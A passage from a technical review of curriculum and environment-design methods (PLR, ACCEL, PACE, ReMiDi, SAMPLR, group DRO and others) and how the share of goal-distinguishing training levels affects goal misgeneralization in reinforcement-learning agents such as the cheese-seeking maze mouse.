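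They tested agents on eight hand-designed mazes, all of which required the key in the key version. They also tried Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the agent pushes boxes onto marked squares. The table shows the share of test levels solved, averaged over eight runs per method.

| Method | Score | Minigrid | Minigrid with key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | None | 76% | 52% | 0% |
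| Sampling for Learnability | Learnability | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| PLR | Positive value loss | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR | MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR | MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL | Positive value loss | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL | MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL | MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |

The choice of score matters much more in the key version of Minigrid than in the ordinary one. PLR with positive value loss solved 3% of the key mazes, far below domain randomization, and changing only the score raised this to 84%. This is the clearest evidence that a bad regret estimate can deprive an agent of rare levels that random sampling would have supplied. PAIRED also did extremely poorly there, and Mead and colleagues attribute this to the antagonist never having learned to use the key either.

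In Sokoban, however, ACCEL solved more than twice as many levels with MaxMC as with MNA. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, because a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable, but many of the solvable ones are hard. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC may work better when difficult levels make up a larger share of the solvable ones. In the gridworlds, distinguishing levels are rare among solvable levels, so the key mazes are a closer comparison than Sokoban.

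The factor *S* is the main obstacle to using MNA against a wrong goal. An agent that explores at random will occasionally pick up the key and open the door, after which the level can score highly. A mouse that consistently walks to the corner and stays there may never reach the cheese, so the level's score may stay at zero. Replacing the "never solved" test with an independent check that the level is solvable would remove this obstacle where such a check exists, but nobody appears to have tested this change.

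Mead and colleagues also used MNA to train a level generator, Dynamic Environment Generation (DEGen). It builds each part of a maze only when the agent is about to see it, so it can learn which additions caused trouble. DEGen solved 93% of the key mazes after training on 13 by 13 grids. With 21 by 21 training grids it solved 80%, compared with 43% for PLR and 31% for ACCEL, both using MNA. Random sampling and editing evidently produce useful levels less often as the number of possible levels grows. Training with DEGen took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL. The method also relies on the agent seeing only part of the level at a time, so it would be of little use for a mouse that sees its whole maze from the start.

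### Measuring how much the agent changes

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, score a level by how much a trial update on it changes the policy's parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. The agent plays the level, and the program calculates an update, measures it and then discards it. If θ stands for the parameters and η for the size of the training step:

score = ‖θ_new − θ_old‖² / η

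A short derivation justifies the formula above. For a small update, the agent's objective improves by approximately the gradient, the direction of steepest improvement, multiplied by the change in parameters. If the update follows the gradient exactly, the change is η times the gradient, so the gradient is the change divided by η. Substituting this into the approximation gives the formula. Yuan and colleagues describe this as motivation, not as an exact account of training with PPO.

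On 12 hand-designed Minigrid mazes, agents trained with PACE solved 83% on average, compared with 70% for PLR, 65% for both Robust PLR and ACCEL, and 60% for domain randomization. PACE agents also did best in much larger mazes of 51 by 51 cells, where they solved 72%. In Craftax, a complex survival game, they earned the highest average reward, 31.2. Domain randomization, which does not select levels, came second with 27.7, again ahead of the methods that use the older scores (PLR, Robust PLR and ACCEL).

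These margins may be somewhat too high, because Yuan and colleagues chose the method's settings using the same 12 mazes and 20 Craftax levels on which they report results. They did not use the larger mazes to choose settings. Their summary statistics for Craftax also differ between the text and a table, although PACE leads in both.

None of these tests set a true goal against a proxy, but the formula gives some idea of what would happen if they did. In a standard policy, the update to an action's preference is proportional to the advantage times 1 − *q*, where *q* is the action's probability. When a mouse steps towards the corner with 99% probability and fails to get the 0.9 that the critic predicted, the size of the update is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. When it takes a step with 1% probability and reaches the cheese, getting 0.1 more than predicted, the update is 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099. The score squares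 these updates, so the accidental success counts about 120 times as much as the failure.

PACE could therefore give a distinguishing level a high score soon after an accidental success, but a confident corner-seeker that never reaches the cheese would usually produce only small updates. The exception is when the critic shares parameters with the policy and the program counts those parameters. A badly wrong prediction by the critic could then produce a large update by itself, so the score would behave partly like absolute value loss and pick out both sealed pockets and far-side mazes that the mouse has never solved.

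The squared change is also positive whichever way the parameters move. A large update gets a high score whether it teaches the mouse to fetch the cheese, reinforces its habit of going to the corner, or consists mostly of noise from a few unusual episodes. Early in training, an ordinary maze that teaches the mouse to reach the corner more quickly could score as high as one that teaches it to look for cheese.

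## How the supply changes as training goes on

Regret depends on the current policy, so the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals should rise while the mouse navigates well but heads for the corner, then fall once it fetches the cheese.

### The rise and fall of the share

A short calculation gives an idea of how large the swing can be. Suppose an adversary draws solvable mazes at random and keeps only those in which the mouse fails. If the mouse fails in a fraction *f*_D of distinguishing mazes and a fraction *f*_O of ordinary ones, then:

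distinguishing share of the kept mazes = α*f*_D / (α*f*_D + (1 − α)*f*_O)

With invented but plausible failure rates, the share goes through this cycle:

| Stage | Fails in ordinary mazes | Fails in distinguishing mazes | Share kept, α = 1% | Share kept, α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 90% | 90% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Navigates well, seeks the corner | 1% | 95% | 49% | 9% |
| Has learned to fetch the cheese | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
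| Starts to slip back | 1% | 20% | 17% | 2% |

The last row shows that a relapse raises the share again, which helps correct it, but only after the mouse has started to fail. Suppose the mouse needs a share of 10% to keep the true goal, roughly what random sampling needs to teach it in Cheese in the Corner. At a base share of 1%, the kept share reaches 10% only when the mouse fails in 11% of distinguishing mazes, so training could settle there and never eliminate the remaining failures. If the mouse navigated better and failed in only 0.1% of ordinary mazes, a failure rate of 1.1% in the distinguishing ones would be enough. Keeping a goal may also take a smaller share than learning it, but nobody has measured the share required.

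A real buffer responds more slowly than this calculation suggests. Robust PLR and ACCEL keep a mastered level until a higher-scoring one displaces it, so the share can stay high for a while after the mouse has learned the true goal. ACCEL's edited copies prolong this when the edits leave the cheese in place.

No experiment has tracked this cycle in a task with a known proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report the share of distinguishing levels only as an average over the whole run. An average of 30% could come from a steady 30%, or from 90% for the first third of training and 0% afterwards.

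Longer training runs in Cheese on a Dish provide some indirect evidence against a lasting relapse. Mice trained with the adaptive methods for 500 million steps misgeneralized slightly less often than those trained for 200 million. However, each setting had three runs, and the mice were tested only once every 100 million steps, or about 3,050 replay cycles, so a mouse could have lost the true goal and regained it between tests.

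### Whether the proxy can come back

When distinguishing levels become scarce, the penalty for seeking the corner disappears. But a mouse that takes the shortest route to the cheese already gets the full return in ordinary mazes, so it has little to gain from seeking the corner instead. A relapse would have to come from random drift or from an attraction to the corner that training never removed.

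Brown and Young's object-seeking agents (May 2026) provide evidence that such attractions can survive. In 8 by 8 mazes, the agents earned 1 for reaching their object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. All 108 agents trained on one object for 3 million steps, and 96 of them then trained for another 3 million, in some cases on the same object. Afterwards, every agent faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

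The agents kept much of what they had learned first. One that trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although the second stage had never rewarded either. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew in the second stage, and it learned less about the new feature. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross.

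Brown and Young also built a model that reproduces these effects. It gives each colour and shape a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training on an object changes the values of its features until their sum reaches a fixed target. Suppose the target is 1, all values start at zero, and every feature is equally easy to learn:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
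| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

When training on the red cross begins in the third row, red is already worth 0.5. That is 0.5 short of the target, so red and cross each gain 0.25. The value of diamond doesn't change because no diamond is present.

The full model, which lets features differ in how easily agents learn them, predicted the more frequent choice in 88% of pairs with a clear preference. That figure covers 298 agents, including some that trained with an irrelevant second object in the maze. A version that left out the first stage was right in 77% of pairs, so the earlier training mattered. A version that included both stages but left out their order was right in 87%, which suggests that order has a fairly small effect overall.

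The simple model suggests that the mouse's proxy, the corner, can survive without taking over again. In ordinary mazes the rewarded cell contains cheese and is also the corner, so each feature gets a value of 0.5. Distinguishing mazes then reward cheese alone, which raises cheese to 1 and leaves the corner at 0.5. If the adversary goes back to ordinary mazes, the two values add up to 1.5, which is above the target of 1, so training lowers both by 0.25 and cheese stays 0.5 ahead.

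This is an extrapolation, since Brown and Young studied objects, not places. They trained each agent with a single random seed, used the same type of network for all of them, and switched between goals abruptly, whereas an adaptive curriculum can switch back and forth many times. Distinguishing mazes also penalize going to the corner, while the blue diamond was only absent from the second stage, so the corner might lose more of its value than the diamond did.

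If the mouse relapses, the levels it mastered long ago keep their low scores until it replays them. Staleness sampling ensures that it does. With the gridworld settings, the mouse would return to a typical stored level about once every 16 to 160 replay cycles, depending on how the program fills each batch, which is a short interval in a run of 6,100 replay cycles.

The estimate based on past returns works well here, although it has trouble finding distinguishing levels. Once the mouse has fetched the cheese in a maze by a short route, the program has recorded a nearly optimal return for that maze. If the mouse later walks to the corner in the same maze, the estimated regret rises sharply to almost its true value.

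Neither mechanism helps with levels that the buffer has discarded. At a base share of 0.001%, the next distinguishing level would appear after about 195 replay cycles of Robust PLR on average, with no record of past returns. A designer could instead archive levels that once had high regret and occasionally train on a few of them. This requires no knowledge of the proxy goal.

### Levels whose regret cannot fall

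The share can also drop while the mouse still has the wrong goal, if other levels have higher regret. The drop can become permanent when that regret is irreducible, as with the two one-way doors. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) call this problem *regret stagnation* in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*.

Their main example is a similar blind choice between the two arms of a T-shaped maze. The reward is 1 for the correct arm and −1 for the other, so guessing returns zero on average and the agent's regret stays at 1. The reward in ordinary mazes is at most 0.9, so regret there never exceeds 0.9. An ideal adversary will therefore keep choosing T-mazes, even if the agent has not yet learned to solve ordinary ones. It would also choose them over the mouse's far-side maze, because a corner-seeker's regret there is only 0.986.

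A smaller example from the same paper shows why minimax regret does not rule this out. The agent chooses once between actions A and B in one of six levels. The levels come in pairs that look identical to the agent:

| Pair | Rewards in one level | Rewards in the other | Best the agent can do | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A: −0.1, B: 0.1 | A: 0.7, B: −0.7 | Choose A 87.5% of the time | 0.175 |
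| Second | A: −0.7, B: 0.7 | A: 0.1, B: −0.1 | Choose B 87.5% of the time | 0.175 |
| Third | A: −1, B: 1 | A: 1, B: −1 | Choose each half the time | 1 |

Because of the third pair, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least 1. An agent that behaves correctly in that pair therefore satisfies minimax regret as long as its regret in the other pairs is at most 1. For instance, it could choose A only 30% of the time in the first pair. Its regret in the second level of that pair would then be 0.98, over five times the regret it could achieve.

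In the experiment, the adversary soon chose only the third pair, and the agent never reached its best possible regret in the other four levels.

Beukman and colleagues' remedy is *Refining Minimax Regret Distributions* (ReMiDi), which trains in stages:

1. Train the agent against a regret-maximizing adversary until neither can improve.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation it can encounter in that adversary's levels. A situation here means everything the agent has observed and done so far in the episode.
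3. Start a new adversary that can use only the remaining levels, and train the agent in situations where its behaviour is still free to change.
4. Repeat until no levels remain.

Each stage leaves the agent's regret in earlier levels unchanged and cannot increase its worst-case regret over the remaining ones. In the example, ReMiDi first settles the third pair, then moves on to the others and reaches the lowest possible regret in all of them.

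The practical version is less exact. It gives each adversary a fixed number of updates, uses at most four buffers in the maze experiments, and rejects a new level if the agent's whole episode there matches one in an earlier buffer. A single network learns throughout, so it could still forget what it learned earlier. Beukman and colleagues suggest periodically returning to old buffers to prevent this.

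ReMiDi and Robust PLR were compared in mazes, with both using exact regret. When half of the randomly drawn levels were T-mazes, Robust PLR ended up training almost entirely on T-mazes. Its agents did poorly on ordinary test mazes, and ReMiDi's agents solved more of them. In another game, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers, and the adversary could hide which one it was. Rewards and penalties were ten times larger when it was hidden. Agents from both methods guessed correctly about one time in 64 when the answer was hidden. When they could see it, ReMiDi's agents always chose correctly, while Robust PLR's had hardly trained on such levels and failed.

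Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to include irreducible regret, and note that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Stagnation doesn't arise in the gridworlds, where the mouse sees the whole maze. Inaccurate regret estimates also reduce it, so better estimates could make it worse in environments the agent sees only partly.

ReMiDi carries its own risk of goal misgeneralization. If the first stage ends before the mouse has learned to fetch the cheese, it could keep seeking the corner in the mazes that had been correcting this behavior.

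### When rare cases become too common

Hidden features cause another problem, even if the adversary keeps moving between levels. The adversary can change which behaviour is best by choosing rare cases more often. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this *curriculum-induced covariate shift*. Their example is a self-driving car that trains mostly on icy roads. The car cannot see the ice, so it learns to assume that roads are icy and drives too slowly in good weather.

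The same thing can happen with a coin that is at the end of the level in 99% of real episodes and in a side room in the other 1%. The agent cannot see the coin until it gets to where the coin is. Collecting the coin gives a reward of 1, and checking the side room on the way reduces the return by 0.1. The agent has no time to come back to the side room later. If the coin is in the side room with probability *q*, going straight to the end returns 1 − *q* on average, while checking the side room first always returns 0.9.

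| Behaviour | Side room in 1% of episodes | Side room in 50% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the end | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Check the side room first | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Checking is better whenever *q* exceeds 10%. An agent trained with the coin in the side room half the time learns to check, and then loses 0.09 per episode in the real game. It has the right goal, but it expects the coin to be in the side room more often than it is.

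In this game, going straight to the end is also the best way to pursue the coin at the real frequencies. An agent pursuing the coin therefore behaves exactly like one with the proxy goal of reaching the end, so counting missed coins would wrongly suggest goal misgeneralization. Neither problem would arise if the agent could see the coin from the start, because it could go to the end when the coin was there and to the side room when it wasn't, whatever the frequencies in training. Jiang and colleagues show more generally that over-sampling does not change the optimal behaviour when the agent's observations reveal the level, as long as training still includes every level that occurs in reality.

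The simplest correction is to draw the hidden feature at its real frequency and let the adversary control everything else. For the coin, that puts the share back to 1%, and the agent seldom practises picking up the coin in the side room. *Sample-Matched PLR* (SAMPLR) instead lets the adversary choose unusual levels but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step of a replayed level:

1. The program calculates how likely each hidden possibility is, given the real frequencies and what the agent has observed so far.
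2. It draws one possibility from those probabilities and sets up a second simulator to match.
3. The agent chooses an action, and the second simulator produces the reward and the next state.
4. The agent learns from that simulated result.

Before the agent has looked in the side room, the second simulator puts the coin there only 1% of the time, so the agent learns that skipping the room is usually worthwhile. If it looks and sees the coin, the probability becomes 100%, and it learns to take the coin. The adversary can therefore give the agent plenty of practice with the rare case without teaching it to expect that case. Jiang and colleagues prove that if this training succeeds to within a small tolerance, the policy is nearly optimal under the real odds in every level, including rare ones.

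The first test of the problem was a game where the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana, without being told which is correct. The apple is correct 70% of the time, but a correct apple is worth 3 and a correct banana is worth 10. Always choosing the banana therefore returns 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average, compared with 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 for the apple. The apple is the better choice only if it is correct more than about 77% of the time.

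Under Robust PLR, the frequency of each fruit swung rapidly during training, repeatedly changing which choice was best. This is the closest thing to a measurement of the rise and fall described above, although neither fruit is a proxy goal. Agents trained this way did worse than those trained with domain randomization, which themselves seldom got through all the rooms. Fixing the fruit at its real frequency while letting the adversary vary the rooms worked best. SAMPLR is equivalent to this in this game, because the hidden fruit affects only the final reward.

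The second test was a racing game with invisible black ice, on which the car can neither accelerate nor brake. Ice covers about 6% of the track on average at the real frequency. The table shows average scores on Formula One tracks over ten runs:

| Method | Real frequency | 40% ice | 60% ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 581 | 95 | −76 |
| Robust PLR | 543 | 43 | −115 |
| Robust PLR, ice at its real frequency | 618 | 75 | −79 |
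| SAMPLR | 616 | 195 | −1 |

SAMPLR did much better on very icy tracks and lost essentially no performance when ice appeared at its real frequency. Surprisingly, Robust PLR gave its agents less ice than random sampling did. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because ice-free tracks allow higher scores, so the agent's regret can be larger there. A regret-based adversary can therefore make a rare but important case even rarer in training.

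SAMPLR needs both a simulator it can reset to any state and the real frequency of the hidden feature. The blog post *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* accepts the first requirement as reasonable but argues that designers rarely know the real frequencies, or even which features they would need to correct.

The post gives the example of an agent that is looking for the exit of a cave and can see only its surroundings. Plants usually grow near the exit, and lava is usually deep inside. An adversary might put lava near the exit to make levels harder, which would teach the agent to ignore or even reverse a useful clue. The post proposes Data Regularised Environment Design (DRED), which trains a generator on a small set of real levels and gradually introduces the new levels it generates. These levels preserve patterns such as plants near exits.

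Preserving the patterns in real levels can be a drawback when the aim is to prevent goal misgeneralization. If every real level has cheese in the corner, the generator will probably put it there too. An agent should learn the link between plants and exits, but it will learn the wrong goal if it relies on the link between cheese and corners, and a generator cannot determine from the level data alone which links to break.

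### What a useful frequency means

For an agent that can see everything relevant, the timing of distinguishing episodes matters more than their average share of training. The agent needs many of them once it navigates well enough to pursue the wrong goal, and later only enough to catch any return to that goal. Training only on distinguishing episodes would not change which policy is optimal, but it could leave the agent less practised in ordinary levels. In Keys and Chests, mice that trained only on distinguishing levels did worse in ordinary ones.

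When the agent cannot see which level it is in, the share also has an upper limit, which is 10% in the coin example. If a learner needed a larger share to stop pursuing the proxy, no constant share would both correct its goal and teach it the right expectations. SAMPLR avoids this conflict by letting the agent train on a rare case often without learning to overestimate how likely it is.

A designer with a known test proxy could check the timing by recording, at every replay cycle, the training share and the agent's return on a fixed set of distinguishing levels held out of training. A falling share with a high return would suggest that the agent has learned the true goal. If both fell, the adversary would be generating too few of the levels that the agent still needs.

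## Whether fixed fraction thresholds can guide environment design

Domain randomization needed distinguishing levels to make up about 1% of training in one gridworld and about 10% in the other two. Someone building a simulator could plausibly respond to these numbers in three ways.

### Three readings of a threshold

A designer could set a minimum share of distinguishing levels, say 10%. This requires no adversary or regret estimate. The designer can check the share before training starts, and a misleading score cannot lower it later. Theorem 1 gives some support for a minimum, since a proxy-seeking policy can count as nearly optimal whenever α is no larger than ε. This is an inference from the results of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who do not recommend a minimum share themselves.

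One view is that environment designers can ignore the thresholds. Theorem 2 holds at any base share. In the experiments, ACCEL with exact regret succeeded at every positive share tested, and with unrestricted edits it succeeded even at zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues take this view of ideal training, which should prevent goal misgeneralization whatever the shift in levels. They do not extend it to current methods, because they found that each one fails below some share.

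The threshold should apply to the share of distinguishing levels the generator produces, because an adaptive method must encounter such levels before it can amplify them. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes domain randomization as the special case of environment design in which every level gets the same score. On that view, 1% and 10% are the thresholds for a generator with no preference among levels, and a more selective generator should have a lower threshold. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain the failures at low shares similarly, saying that a scarcity of distinguishing levels hinders the adversary and a complete absence stops it.

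A simple formula makes this last reading more precise. Let *N* be the number of levels the program draws in a run, and *r* the probability that it stores a distinguishing level once it has drawn one:

expected number stored = *N* × α × *r*

If the expected number is 3, the chance of storing at least one is about 95%. ACCEL draws about 1.6 million random levels in a run of either cheese environment, which gives these minimum base shares:

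| Chance of storing a distinguishing level once drawn | Base share needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0002% |
| 5% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% |

The requirement is for a count of levels, so drawing twice as many levels halves the share needed. That share also depends heavily on the regret estimate. In the last row, a poor estimate brings it within a factor of about five of the 1% that domain randomization needed in Cheese on a Dish. Storing one level is enough only for a method that can make varied copies of it. Robust PLR cannot, so it needs to store many more.

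### How an episode differs from a minority example

Percentages from supervised learning would apply to levels only if a distinguishing episode corrected an agent about as well as a minority example corrects a classifier. This is doubtful for several reasons.

**A label gives the answer, but a reward has to be found.** Suppose a mouse makes a single choice between the cheese and the corner, and chooses the cheese with probability *q*. In supervised learning, a label would mark the cheese as correct, and the usual loss would be −ln *q*. In reinforcement learning, the mouse gets a reward of 1 if it happens to choose the cheese, so its average return is *q*. The network sets *q* through a score that can take any value, and the standard formulas for how strongly training pushes that score upwards are:

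push from a label = 1 − *q*

push from a reward = *q*(1 − *q*)

When the mouse is confidently wrong, *q* is close to zero. The training signal from the label is then at its strongest, while the signal from the reward is very weak. The table also shows the training time, in arbitrary units, needed to raise *q* to one-half if every level is distinguishing.

| Initial chance of choosing the cheese | Push from a label | Push from a reward | Time with labels | Time with rewards |
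|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 3.1 | 13 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 5.6 | 108 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.001 | 7.9 | 1,013 |

All these times would be a hundred times longer at a training share of 1%. PPO would give different numbers, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave their mice a small bonus for varied choices, which helps keep *q* above zero. Even so, a distinguishing level does far more good before the mouse is confident about the corner than afterwards, and no single percentage can reflect that difference.

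**The policy shapes its own data.** Even in a fixed maze, what the mouse experiences depends on where it goes, whereas a photograph of a waterbird on land stays the same whatever the classifier has learned. *Bad Habits* (2023) shows that an agent's own behaviour can create spurious correlations, an effect known as policy confounding. For example, an agent that can see a clock and always reaches a certain junction on step 10 may learn to turn left on step 10 without looking at the junction. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes such habits as shortcuts that work only along the paths the agent usually takes. A designer who counts levels would miss them, because the correlation comes from the agent's route and may not exist in the level distribution.

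A minority example counts once in a dataset, but the share of distinguishing episodes depends on whether the designer counts levels, steps or completed episodes. Suppose 1% of mazes are distinguishing, each maze gets 128 steps, and the program restarts the maze whenever an episode ends. A corner-seeking mouse finishes an ordinary maze in 12 steps, so it completes ten episodes. In a distinguishing maze, it spends all 128 steps on a single failure. Distinguishing mazes then account for 1% of levels and 1% of steps, but only 0.1% of completed episodes. The 128 steps of a failure are also closely related, since the mouse spends most of them standing in the corner, so they teach less than 128 separate examples would.

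**In both the cheese mazes and Keys and Chests, some levels are much easier to solve by accident than others.** If the mouse has a 5% chance of taking any given step away from its usual route, it has about a 5% chance of finding cheese one step off the route. Its chance of finding cheese five steps off is about one in 3 million, because it needs five such steps in a row. A training set with 1% of the first kind of maze could therefore correct the mouse, while the same share of the second kind might have no effect.

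A designer who doesn't know which feature is spurious cannot tell whether the minority fraction is 10% or zero. A partial remedy is to vary many features independently. If each of ten features departs from its usual value in 10% of levels, about 35% of levels will still have the usual value for all ten. This helps only if the spurious feature is among the ten.

Because of these differences, a designer cannot copy a percentage from Waterbirds into a maze generator, but could still measure a threshold in the environment itself, using a known test proxy and the intended learning algorithm. That threshold would apply only to proxies about as easy to learn as the test proxy.

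### Supervised methods that adapt

Most minority-fraction results come from training that treats every example alike, which is comparable to domain randomization. Other supervised learning methods give more weight to the examples a model gets wrong, which makes them closer to an adaptive curriculum.

*Group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, tries to minimize the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues assume that the program knows the group of every training example, such as "waterbird on land". Each update goes as follows:

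1. The program measures the model's loss on a group.
2. It multiplies that group's weight by e^(step size × loss), then rescales all the weights to sum to 1.
3. It updates the model using the weighted loss.

With a step size of 0.01 and two groups' losses fixed at 2.0 and 0.1, the first group's weight relative to the second's grows about 6.7-fold in 100 updates. The weights serve as the adversary, but they depend on loss, whereas minimax regret uses the shortfall from the best achievable result.

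The table compares worst-group accuracy under ordinary training and group DRO:

| Training | Dataset | Ordinary | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the model fits all its data | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| With a strong penalty on large weights | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Stopped early | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% |
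| | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% |

The choice of method changes the result on Waterbirds from 6.7% to 86.0%, with the same images, minority fraction and early stopping. This supports the view that adaptive methods can make a fixed threshold irrelevant. But the gains were large and consistent only when something prevented the model from fitting all its training data.

*Just Train Twice* uses no group labels during training. It trains an ordinary model for a limited time, collects the examples that the model gets wrong, and trains a new model on a dataset that repeats those examples many times. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set but 19.1% of the collected errors, and the errors include 87.5% of all such images. This resembles an adversary that raises the training share of rare cases by looking for failures, without knowing what those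 failures have in common.

The method raised worst-group accuracy on all four datasets tested, including from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. The starting figures are higher than in the group DRO experiments because the researchers tuned their ordinary models for worst-group accuracy too. On average, the method closed three-quarters of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO.

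The method still needed some knowledge of the groups. When the researchers chose settings by average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. With just 119 labelled images to tune on, it reached 86.9% on Waterbirds. An environment designer could likewise keep a small set of distinguishing levels for choosing settings, but would have to guess the proxy to build that set.

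One result in the same paper is a warning for adaptive curricula. The researchers tried updating the list of errors while the final model was training:

| Passes through the data between updates | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 77.1% |
| 20 | 72.1% |
| 30 | 86.8% |
| 50 | 88.6% |

A related method that frequently updates its selection, always concentrating on the examples with the highest current loss, did worse, reaching only 75.9%. The share of waterbirds on land among the examples it selected swung back and forth between 1% and 10% during training. Regret-based methods also keep revising their selection, so they might suffer from similar swings. The gridworld results show that constant revision can work, perhaps because a buffer of 4,096 levels changes slowly and the program keeps drawing new levels.

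### When extra weight stops mattering

Giving rare examples more weight can lose its effect as training continues. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each and varying the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often a network answered "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relationship. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the answer, about the same as the 78% for models that differed only in their random seed.

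Removing photographs of one class had a lasting effect, and weighting the loss to compensate did not undo it. Penalizing large network weights preserved some of the effect of weighting the loss by class.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove why this can happen. ("ERM", or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training on the average loss.) For a linear model with more parameters than examples, the argument runs as follows:

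1. With squared error as the loss, every update adds some multiple of each training input to the model's parameters.
2. The parameters can therefore move only in directions that combinations of the training inputs can produce.
3. If no input is a combination of the others, exactly one point within reach fits every example perfectly.
4. Any weighting that brings the training error to zero must therefore end at that point.

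The weights affect how fast training reaches its final solution, but not which solution it reaches. The proof covers weights that change during training, including those of group DRO, and Zhai and colleagues extend it to very wide neural networks. They also prove that penalizing large parameters does not help unless the penalty is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

The choice of loss matters as well. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame losses that shrink exponentially as a model becomes more confident, such as the standard cross-entropy loss. A rough calculation shows the difference. Let *z* measure how confidently the model gets an example right, and give one example ten times the weight of another. If the loss is e^(−*z*), the two pull equally on the model when:

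10e^(−*z*₁) = e^(−*z*₂), so *z*₁ = *z*₂ + 2.3

That lead of 2.3 becomes negligible as both values grow without limit. If the loss is instead 1/*z*, the pulls are equal when 10/*z*₁² = 1/*z*₂², so *z*₁ stays about 3.2 times as large as *z*₂ however long training lasts. Wang and colleagues show that losses that shrink more slowly, like this one, restore the effect of weighting.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why weights help at first. They trained a network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under ordinary training, it could tell the two common classes apart by step 40, but the two rare ones only at step 183. With extra weight on the rare classes, it could tell both pairs apart by about step 70. In their simplified model, common classes are learned faster by a factor of roughly the square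 root of the imbalance (about 3.2 here), and suitable weights remove the difference. Both kinds of training eventually reach the same solution. These experiments involved rare classes without a spurious feature, so they are only indirect evidence about proxy goals.

### Fresh levels and replayed levels

Extra weight loses its effect because the model can fit every training example. Domain randomization avoids this by always generating new levels. If the mouse still seeks the corner, new distinguishing mazes keep penalizing it throughout training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis note that weighting does achieve its aim in the limit of unlimited data, which new levels approximate.

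Replaying a stored level is more like adding weight to an example, and the mouse may memorize the level in the same way. In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game, then trained a simple classifier to identify the level from the agent's internal activity. The classifier was right 49% of the time when the agent had sampled levels uniformly and 35% when replay had favoured levels with large value errors, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Replay reduced the problem in that comparison, but plenty of information about individual levels remained.

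Garcin and colleagues also use a bound on the generalization gap:

generalization gap ≤ √(2*D*² × *I* / *L*)

Here *L* is the number of training levels, *I* is the mutual information between the policy and those levels, and *D* reflects the range of possible returns. With *I* fixed, increasing *L* from 31 to 3,100 makes the bound ten times smaller. The bound applies to performance on new levels from the same distribution, so it does not distinguish failures caused by a wrong goal from failures caused by poor navigation. It suggests that the number of different levels that distinguish between goals matters, as well as how often the agent plays them.

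Unlike fixed weighting, replay can replace a maze once the mouse has memorized it, but this corrects the mouse only if the new maze is also distinguishing. The convergence proof of Zhai and colleagues assumes that every example keeps some positive weight, so it does not directly cover a buffer that discards levels. Editing falls between replay and random sampling because the walls and starting cells are new, but the cheese stays where it was in an older maze unless an edit moves it.

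### Choosing a method at a base share of 0.1%

Suppose a designer has the Cheese in the Corner simulator, in which 0.1% of random mazes have the cheese outside the corner, and can run 200 million training steps. Plain domain randomization would supply about 1,600 distinguishing mazes, which is far too few. A mouse that always went to the corner would lose at most 0.001 of its average return, so the designer could not detect this behavior from the training curve.

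The designer could raise the share by hand, replay mazes with high regret, or also edit them:

| | Fix the share at 10% | Replay by regret | Edit high-regret mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer must know | Which feature separates the goals | How to estimate regret | How to estimate regret, and which features to make editable |
| Distinguishing mazes drawn at random | About 156,000 | About 3,100 | About 1,600, plus edited copies |
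| Approximate running time | 40 minutes | 80 minutes | 80 minutes |
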